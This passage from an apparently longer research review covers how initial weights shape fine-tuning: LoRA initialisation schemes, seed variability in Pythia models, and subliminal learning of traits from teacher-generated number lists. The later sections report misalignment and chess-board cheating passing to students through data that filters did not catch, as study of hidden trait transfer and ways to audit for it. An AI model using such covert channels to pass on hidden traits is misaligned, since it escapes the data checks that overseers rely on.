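The best regime depends on the task. Strong reuse works best when the new task needs all the pretrained features, and the third regime works best when it needs entirely different ones. The mixed regime works best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features. It can also help after pretraining on too little data, because fine-tuning can correct features the model learned badly during pretraining.

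The tests on real networks support the importance of relative scale. For image networks, the benefit of smaller initial weights in the early layers persisted with a more even split of the classes and when the new task was to recognise photographed digits. It also persisted with Adam, but was weaker. As expected in the mixed regime, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions in the final layer's representation, and nearly all the remaining ones came from pretraining.

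For the other test, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it on modular arithmetic with nine moduli. Smaller initial embeddings generally gave lower errors. Moduli whose prime factors had appeared in pretraining, such as 55 = 5 × 11, were easier than those whose factors were all new, such as 49, which suggests the networks reused features tied to the factors.

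The theory cannot explain why the 278 city models differed, because they all started with the same scale of random weights. But it shows that two pretrained networks can compute the same function but differ in whether fine-tuning reuses their features.

### Are larger models more consistent?

Other research on the Pythia models is more reassuring about pretraining seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, and learning went through the same phases at about the same times. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their training loss.

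Even in this study, models with similar averages often gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, two models with that kappa would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuning can leave similar differences. Copies of RoBERTa averaged 68% accuracy on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but pairs of them disagreed on 21% of the questions.

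van der Wal and colleagues also report that internal representations were stable. They mostly checked how well simple classifiers could read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each model. Two city models could likewise both contain the cities' coordinates and still differ in how well they supported a new task. The findings about Pythia and the city models are therefore compatible, since one study measured average performance on standard tests and the other measured OOD accuracy after fine-tuning.

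The effect of model size is harder to determine. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models, also from the Pythia family, converged late in training, after two earlier phases. Models with different seeds first became more alike as they learned how common each word was, then diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. The late convergence was also uneven, and predictions of rare words could end up further apart than before training.

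Specific abilities also appear more reliably in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned to, but all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million weights. The ability appeared suddenly, when the model learned attention patterns that let it find and copy the earlier number. Inserting those patterns into a checkpoint from just before the ability appeared gave it most of the ability.

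However, a larger model may only move the uncertainty to harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues argue that the share of seeds that succeed at a task rises gradually with model size, rather than the ability appearing at a fixed threshold, so results vary most when a task is neither easy nor impossible for models of that size. The results on the two-fact test fit this description. The ten 410M seeds had all learned to continue a sequence, but they scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on this test, a wider range than at 160M. Those ten include the two outlier runs, which may account for some of the spread, and each range comes from a single fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park did not test larger models, so it is unknown how much the pretraining seed affects fine-tuning in models of the size companies now deploy.

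## How LoRA adapters are initialised

Developers often fine-tune a large model by freezing its pretrained weights and training only an adapter. Most research on how to initialise adapters is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### Why the start matters when the adapter does nothing

A layer of the pretrained model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA adds a second term, so the layer's output becomes

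Wx + (α/r)BAx.

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B converts those numbers into a change in the output. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 12,288.

In the standard setup, A starts with random values and B starts at zero. The product BA is then zero, so adding the adapter leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The values in A still affect what the adapter learns. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full matrix, the gradient is (α/r)BᵀG for A and (α/r)GAᵀ for B. While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too, so the first step changes only B. With plain gradient descent and step size η, that step changes the layer's matrix by

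−η(α/r)²GAᵀA.

On the first step, full fine-tuning would change the weight matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient. LoRA's update has an extra factor, AᵀA, which removes every part of the gradient outside the input directions spanned by the rows of A.

In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) measured what share of the differences between classes' average representations lies in the directions that A spans, using a classification task. For random directions, the expected share is r/d, where r is the rank and d is the input width, or about 1% with rank 8 and width 768. Directions based on the model's own activations captured up to 84%. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, the squared size of the first gradient for B is proportional to this share, so going from 1% to 84% makes that gradient about nine times larger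 if A has the same scale.

A can change once B is no longer zero, but how much it changes varies widely. In BERT classification, Subedi and colleagues found that the overall size of A stayed within 5% of its initial value for the first three passes through the data. In reasoning tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, the size of A grew about sixfold over three passes.

The cow example shows why this matters for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose both pretrained weights are zero and the adapter has rank 1, with α = 1. If A stays at (1, 0), the adapter can use only the cow's shape, and training ends at weights of (1, 0). If A stays at (0, 1), it can use only the grass, and training ends at (0, 1). Both fit every training photograph, but they give opposite answers for a cow on a beach. If A trains as well, in very small steps, the result also depends on its initial size:

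| Start of A | Output for a cow on a beach, A frozen | Output for a cow on a beach, A trained |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 |

If A starts large, the adapter can fit the data with a small B. The gradient to A is then almost zero, so A keeps its initial direction. If A starts small, it has to grow before the adapter can fit anything. Training increases both entries of A equally, and this growth soon outweighs the initial difference between them.

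### Where the starting values come from

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a random A and a zero B. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, sort them by the information they use. These are the main ones:

| Scheme | Start of A | Start of B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | Random | Zero |
| Reversed | Zero | Random |
| Init[AB] | Random | Random |
| PiSSA | Strongest input directions of W | Matching output directions |
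| MiLoRA | Weakest input directions of W | Matching output directions |
| LoRA-GA | Strongest input directions of the task gradient | Next-strongest output directions |
| CorDA | Directions from W combined with typical inputs | Matching output directions |
| EVA | Directions in which the layer's inputs vary most | Zero |
| PivotLoRA | As EVA, but only at positions used for the prediction | Zero |

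Reversing the standard setup, so that B is random and A is zero, also leaves the model unchanged at first. The first step then changes only A, and the adapter's output stays within the directions that the random B spans. He et al. report earlier findings that this setup works less well and is more sensitive to the learning rate. In *Merge before Forget*, Qiao and Mahdavi (2025) trained 15 adapters on different tasks and found that the A matrices were much more alike than the B matrices. They attribute this to different learning dynamics. One would also expect this result if the adapters all started from the same random A and A changed little, because independently drawn random matrices of this size would have almost no similarity.

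PiSSA and MiLoRA initialise the adapter using the singular value decomposition of the pretrained weights, which writes W as a sum of simple terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. PiSSA puts the r strongest terms into the adapter and freezes the rest, while MiLoRA does the same with the r weakest. For example, if a layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, then with rank 1, PiSSA trains the part that multiplies by 3 and MiLoRA trains the part that multiplies by 1. In both schemes BA is not zero at the start, so the developer subtracts it from the frozen weights to keep the model's initial output unchanged.

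LoRA-GA instead initialises A and B by decomposing the gradient that full fine-tuning would use on the new task. This makes the adapter's first step as close as possible to that of full fine-tuning.

The remaining schemes use activations, the vectors that reach a layer when the model processes text. EVA runs some of the training data through the model and sets A to the directions in which the activations vary most. CorDA combines the activations with W and decomposes the result. To help the model learn a task, it uses activations from examples of that task and initialises the adapter with the strongest components. It can instead protect existing knowledge by using activations from general questions and answers and initialising the adapter with the weakest components.

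Subedi and colleagues' PivotLoRA uses only the positions that matter for the prediction, such as a special token that BERT uses to classify a text. After three passes through the data, it also replaces the rows of A with perpendicular rows of length 1 that span the same space, and adjusts B so that BA stays the same. The replacement changes later training steps. For example, if the rows of A are (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), a plain gradient step on B moves the layer 400 times as far along the first direction as along the second, given equal gradients along both. After the replacement, the two movements are equal.

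### Larger updates or better directions

The usual justification for PiSSA is that the strongest directions of W hold the most important features. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the directions hardly matter. In their account, large singular values give A and B large initial values, which lead to larger updates. To test this, they designed LoRAM, which takes its directions from fixed sine waves and its scale from the size of the pretrained weights.

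They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics with rank 128 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Plain LoRA scored 40.3%, PiSSA 51.5% and LoRAM 51.1%. MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular values, scored 39.8%. The researchers also replaced the directions of four other schemes with sine waves, while keeping the initial size of BA the same. The averages below cover two mathematics tests and two coding tests, at ranks 16 and 128:

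| Scheme | Original directions | Sine-wave directions |
|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| CorDA | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| PiSSA | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| LoRA-GA | 27.4 | 23.6 |

PiSSA and MiLoRA lost little or nothing, which supports the argument as it applies to schemes based on the weights alone. LoRA-GA lost 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues count this as support too, because LoRA-GA's directions make the adapter's gradients as large as possible. But if a direction can increase the size of the updates, direction and size aren't competing explanations. In the BERT analysis, too, well-chosen directions help by making the first gradient larger.

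If PiSSA mainly makes updates larger, a higher learning rate should have much the same effect on plain LoRA. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two are closely related. With Adam and a zero B, for example, multiplying α by four has the same effect as multiplying B's learning rate by four. Yet their Llama comparison used the same low learning rate of 0.00002 for every scheme except a variant that gives B a higher one.

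Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The results below are for Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics with rank 128 and batches of 128:

| Start | Accuracy at 0.00002 | At 0.0002 | At 0.0011 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 7.0% | 15.9% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Init[AB] | 7.1% | 16.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
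| MiLoRA | 9.6% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| PiSSA | 11.8% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 20.7% |

PiSSA was well ahead of plain LoRA at the lowest of these rates and behind it at the highest, and its best result was only 0.3 points above LoRA's best. Across the models and tasks that Lee and colleagues tested, the best results of the different methods were usually within one or two points of each other. These small differences depended on the rank. On the mathematics task with Gemma, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 or below and led by 0.3 at rank 256.

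One explanation for the different learning rates is the curvature of the loss at the start of training. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so training diverges once η exceeds 2/λ. On a small Qwen model, PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. LoRA-GA started with up to a hundred times the curvature and needed a rate about 18 times lower.

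This casts doubt on many earlier results, because 46 of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues examined presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge one possible exception to their conclusion, a gradient-based scheme called LoRA-One. In an earlier study that also tried many learning rates, LoRA-One kept a lead of about two points on a Llama model.

The survey by He and colleagues compared LoRA-GA with plain LoRA on GSM8K, using Llama-3.1-8B. At a very low learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51%, and the best variant overall scored only 0.08 points higher. Each result comes from a single seed, so the 0.08-point difference is not evidence that the variant is better, but the 11-point gap at the low rate is probably real. LoRA-GA's initial gradients were about a hundred times larger than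 plain LoRA's, which helps most when the steps are too small.

The starting point matters more when training takes fewer steps, as in the cow example with a few conflicting photographs. When He and colleagues increased the batch size to 256, which leaves fewer updates for the same data, plain LoRA fell from 72.7% to 65.3%, while LoRA-GA had no comparable drop. They also found that the differences between the methods shrank with more data or smaller batches.

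### When few examples are available

Those studies used tens of thousands of training examples for most of their tasks. Subedi and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT on between 16 and 256. They compared 13 methods on six classification tasks at five dataset sizes, with three seeds each. PivotLoRA beat plain LoRA in 29 of the 30 combinations. The average scores below separate the effect of the starting directions from that of the later adjustment to A:

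| Labelled examples | Plain LoRA | Start from activations only | PivotLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.402 | 0.415 | 0.451 |
| 32 | 0.428 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.488 | 0.546 | 0.575 |
| 128 | 0.566 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 256 | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.641 |

With full training sets, PivotLoRA's average lead was only 0.4 points. Subedi and colleagues conclude that direction matters when labelled data are scarce and the chosen directions fit the task. Their measure of fit, the share of class differences that the directions capture, correlated with PivotLoRA's gain at 0.93 across seven tasks at 64 examples.

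The benefit of the starting directions peaks at 5.8 points with 64 examples and is only 1.3 points with 16. One likely reason is that 16 examples are too few to estimate eight useful directions. Subedi and colleagues show that the estimation error grows as the number of examples falls. For BERT, it rose rapidly once the model's width was about ten times the number of examples.

The number of training steps could also explain the pattern. Every run made 15 passes through the data in batches of 16, so a run with 16 examples had 15 steps and one with 256 had 240. The advantage may therefore fade because training lasts longer, and not only because the data contain more information. Training on 16 examples for 240 steps would separate these two explanations.

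It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from direction alone. PivotLoRA's A started about 70 times smaller than plain LoRA's in these tests, so larger initial values cannot explain the gain. As a control, the researchers trained a random A with the same learning rates as the activation-based one. On news classification with 64 examples, the random version scored 0.444 and the activation-based version scored 0.751. But they drew the random A as in plain LoRA, and if it kept plain LoRA's much larger scale, those learning rates may have been too high for it. A fairer control would use random directions at PivotLoRA's scale.

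Tuning the learning rate on three of the tasks, again with 64 examples, reduced some of the gaps but did not eliminate them. PivotLoRA averaged 0.667, the activation-based start alone 0.655 and plain LoRA 0.622. This is the best evidence that direction itself can matter, although the remaining advantage is moderate.

Larger models showed a similar pattern. With 64 examples, PivotLoRA beat plain LoRA in all five classification settings on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but with 256 examples it did so in only two. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 128 examples scored 33.2% with PivotLoRA and 28.7% with plain LoRA. On text summarisation with GPT-2, the two methods performed about equally, even with little training data.

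### What the model forgets

The starting point might also affect how well a model keeps abilities not needed for the new data. MiLoRA is designed to change the weakest directions of W because this should do the least damage. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and then measuring its average accuracy on three commonsense and science tests.

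They compared it with methods that penalise changes to the adapter throughout training. Their own method, LaLoRA, adds the penalty

λ Σᵢ pᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

to the loss, where θᵢ⁰ is the initial value of an adapter weight, and pᵢ measures how strongly that weight affects performance on examples of the old abilities. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler version treats all the weights as equally important. For both, the results below use the strength that the researchers chose to protect old abilities:

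| Method | Old abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| MiLoRA | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| LaLoRA | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 65.7% | 18.4% |

MiLoRA preserved slightly more than plain LoRA, and LaLoRA preserved considerably more, with a similar loss in mathematics performance. A constraint that lasted throughout fine-tuning had a larger effect than a better start alone, as with the copied representations in the city models. LaLoRA's penalty depends on the start. The importance pᵢ comes from squared gradients, and the gradient for A is zero when B is zero, so the formula restricts only changes to B.

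In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer network that learns one task in full and a second through LoRA. If the network's features for the first task had not yet specialised, LoRA disturbed them less than full fine-tuning did, but its initialisation made it slower to learn the second task. Raising the adapter's rank improved performance on the second task only until the rank was high enough to represent that task's features, while forgetting kept growing with rank. Freezing the neurons most important to the first task greatly reduced forgetting.

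When tasks arrive one after another, a developer can also initialise the next adapter from earlier ones. Qiao and Mahdavi take a set of perpendicular directions from the previous adapter, start the next one from them, then merge the two. They show that, if the model stays close to its linear approximation, the change in BA between two tasks bounds the drop in performance on the earlier task. This is a reason to start near the previous solution, but the method also relies on its merging rule, so its results cannot be attributed to the starting point alone.

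### Unfamiliar inputs and alignment

Forgetting tests measure whether a model can still do what it did before, so they do not show which rule it has learned from new data that fit several rules. The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, He and colleagues and Subedi and colleagues do not show this either, because they score each model on the kind of task it was fine-tuned for. Two adapters could get the same score on GSM8K and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as the two cow detectors do. Lee and colleagues note that benchmark accuracy is not the only way to judge an adapter.

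The barriers between T5 adapters with different initial weights suggest that such differences are possible, but do not prove that they occur. A direct test would keep the pretrained model and the data fixed, tune the learning rate for each scheme, and compare equally accurate models on inputs where the rules they might have learned give different answers, such as the misleading sentence pairs in HANS. To test alignment, researchers could do the same with models trained on demonstrations of good behaviour that two different motives would explain.

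### Training the classifier head first

There is clearer evidence about unfamiliar inputs for the classifier head, since Kumar and colleagues improved OOD accuracy by training it first.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained network computes one feature, k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, with k₁ = k₂ = 1, and a new head multiplies it by h. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the pretrained feature is already perfect and the head only needs to be 1. Every training input is (1, 0), with target 1. Training can change h and k₁, but not k₂, because x₂ is always zero. With very small steps of gradient descent, h² − k₁² stays constant, which determines where training ends:

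| Head at the start | Head at the end | k₁ at the end | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right output on (0, 1) is also 1. In the first two rows, training corrects part of the head's error by changing k₁, so the trained head no longer fits k₂, which hasn't changed. If the developer trains the head alone first, it reaches 1, and no error remains that would change k₁. Starting the head at zero leaves k₁ unchanged for only the first step, just as starting B at zero does for A.

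However, training the head first can also preserve a shortcut that the pretrained features favour. With BERT, it hardly changed the models' scores on examples where word overlap is misleading.

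## Training on the outputs of a model with the same starting weights

A model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could pick up a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, works best when both models come from the same base model, so a model's starting weights help determine what it learns from the numbers.

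### A preference learned from numbers

In the standard experiment, researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the instruction, on the remaining replies, then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

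*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. The student named the cat in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, named it in 2.9%.

More worrying traits can also transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning could make a student misaligned. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess environment, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The training used the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which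 hold more information than the numbers alone.

The same group trained a teacher to count letters and collected its answers to unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

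In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used teachers made misaligned by narrow fine-tuning. Misalignment passed to students with the same starting weights as the teacher, even when the students wrote all the training text and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token. The teacher determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most, while the data affected how misaligned the student became.

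### Recognising digits after training on noise

The effect also occurs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the other three also change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

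The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. It learns only to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit or a label. Across 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues used a similar network with one hidden layer. The student's accuracy was 75.2% when it shared its initial weights with the teacher and 9.5% when it did not. Training only the student's hidden layer gave 73.1%, while training only the weights of the extra outputs left accuracy at chance. The ability therefore passes through the hidden layer, which both kinds of output use.

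### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the first step of this process. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after a small change. J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. For any input, the teacher's outputs are approximately

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ.

The student still has the weights θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by Jδ. If it minimises half the squared difference, the gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJδ. One step with learning rate η therefore moves its weights by

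ηJᵀJδ.

To see whether this step follows the teacher's change, take its dot product with δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|².

A squared length is never negative, so if the teacher's change δ and the student's step are both small, no input can move the student in the opposite direction to δ. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for that input. If δ came from a small gradient step that reduced the teacher's errors on digits, the student's step also reduces those errors or leaves them unchanged, even if the student's training inputs are pure noise.

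A model with one trainable weight, a, shows why the start matters. It has two outputs, one for a trait and one for numbers, and each multiplies a by a fixed initial value. In the teacher, the trait output is 2a and the number output is 3a. Training moves a from 0 to 0.5, so the trait output becomes 1 and the number output becomes 1.5. Three students then learn to give the number output of 1.5:

| Student | Trait output | Number output | Final a | Final trait output |
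|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 2a | 3a | 0.5 | 1 |
| Different start | 2a | −3a | −0.5 | −1 |
| Different start | 0.5a | 3a | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three students fit the data perfectly. The first acquires the teacher's trait, the second its opposite, and the third a weaker version. Someone who saw only the training data could not tell which outcome to expect.

In general, if the starts differ, the student has its own matrix J_S, and the two models' outputs may already differ by some amount g before the teacher changes. The overlap is then proportional to

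(J_Sδ)·(Jδ + g).

This is a product of two different vectors, so it can be negative. The same weight may also have a different role in each network. If so, even a move along δ might not produce the teacher's trait.

The theorem covers only one small gradient step from the shared start, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. It doesn't cover later steps, when J has changed, or large values of δ, for which the linear approximation fails. Adam can also break the guarantee because it rescales each weight's step separately. The standard cat experiment is not a direct example of the theorem because the system prompt changes the teacher's input but not its weights. The theorem applies more directly to the fine-tuned teachers that Cloud and colleagues also used.

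### What happens over many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the overlap continues through training. At each step, they compared the gradient for copying the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The gradients pointed in partly the same direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

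This small overlap was enough to teach the student about digits. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well. A weaker intervention, which penalised changes to the extra outputs early in training and then phased out the penalty, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

Li and colleagues explain the result by splitting the student's movement into three terms: one that never opposes the teacher's change and two that may either support or oppose it. They argue that these two average out over many steps, though this is not mathematically guaranteed.

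They also found that the student learned more from noise images than from real digit images. They attribute this to noise activating more of the network, so that the teacher's change shows up in more ways. The pattern was similar in Qwen. Students named the cat in 90.8% of answers when trained on replies to random numbers, 63.1% when trained on replies to gibberish and 34.3% when trained on replies to medical questions.

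### How much of the start has to match

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia and OLMo models to separate the effect of sharing random initial weights from that of sharing pretrained weights. They counted a student as showing transfer if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table gives the share of such students and their median increase in that probability:

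| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Random initial weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) only | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

Transfer was more common than chance would explain in every row, so a shared start is not necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions under which a student's first step will follow the teacher's change but does not rule out transfer under other conditions. Sharing the pretrained weights made by far the largest difference. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The medians exclude students that showed no transfer, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than the table suggests.

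Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The city models fit this pattern, since copying a teacher's outputs did not help students with different pretraining seeds.

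Preferences can pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. Andrew Draganov and colleagues showed this using answers to everyday instructions, after filtering out mentions of the preference. But the filter may have missed some hints. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. A different AI judge rejected about half of a sample of the answers with such words, but only 2% of those without. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the new judge, students trained with rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. So some of this transfer seems to be ordinary learning from the meaning of the text.

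### The same start can still lead to different solutions

A student with the same starting weights as its teacher may still fit the teacher's numbers without acquiring its preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer of preferences to LoRA because, in its experiments, the transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned.

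However, they had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times did not work as well, because high-rank students mostly memorised them.

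Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple change that accounts for all the lists at once. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can memorise the lists instead. Lowering the rank, penalising large weight changes and adding examples all make memorisation harder, and each increased transfer. This is another case of underspecification. The shared start makes the teacher's solution available, and the training settings affect whether the student finds it.

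Plain SGD can also produce subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues produced it with SGD using 100,000 different examples, and Tang and colleagues did so by fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

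These results show what is possible more than what a typical developer would see, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rates that produced the best predictions of new number lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

A test that omits the system prompt used in training can also miss a preference that transferred. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with that prompt and 12.9% without it, not far above the 8.9% before training.

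### Finding the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the hidden trait by asking language models to judge the data and by placing examples in a model's prompt. Neither method worked, but someone who has the right model may still be able to recover the trait.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to write the numbers. In theory, given enough data, the teacher's own prompt fits best. They trained a set of vectors to replace the prompt, asked the same model to put those vectors into words, and kept the wordings that best predicted the data. The resulting prompts named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while those found by seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

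The method sometimes found the trait in data even though a student trained on that data had not learned it. Such an audit can therefore show that the data contain a trait without showing that a particular student will learn it.

### How the numbers carry a trait

Blank and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference.

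This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could produce in the original model tended to be the ones students learned from numbers. The account may also explain why transfer between models is weak. Steering Qwen towards a trait made it better at predicting the numbers it had written under the matching instruction, but steering OLMo towards the same traits made it worse at predicting those numbers.

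A single steering vector seems insufficient for complex skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student on unrelated text from the teacher. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, and those from a steering vector optimised directly for the task explained 39%. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the figures were 29% for the student and 11% for the vector. This is consistent with the theorem, in which δ can be any small change to the weights. The comparison tested only vectors added at a single layer, so steering several layers might do better.

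Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose that the teacher acts like a random network when it writes numbers. A preference for owls might make certain numbers more likely because of accidental connections in the teacher's weights that have nothing to do with owls. Training on those numbers can then pass the preference to a student with the same accidental connections, but not to a model without them. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference was 1.9 times as large as without the noise in Gemma, and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it.

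Their account would also explain why small changes to the data can destroy the effect. Earlier studies largely eliminated transfer by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text, which may break patterns that affect only models with the original weights. However, Blank and colleagues found that paraphrases can still carry the trait if the biased teacher writes them.

Number frequencies alone can produce much of the transfer in some models, while others seem to rely more on context or order. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a list. Training on these draws retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

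Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with the steering account. When they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student's activations shifted in the same direction, but they found no such match when they used a system prompt instead. This is weak evidence against steering, because they took their comparison vector from requests to describe animals, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the teacher's actual instruction. Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector on numbers from a prompted teacher, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that one vector is enough.

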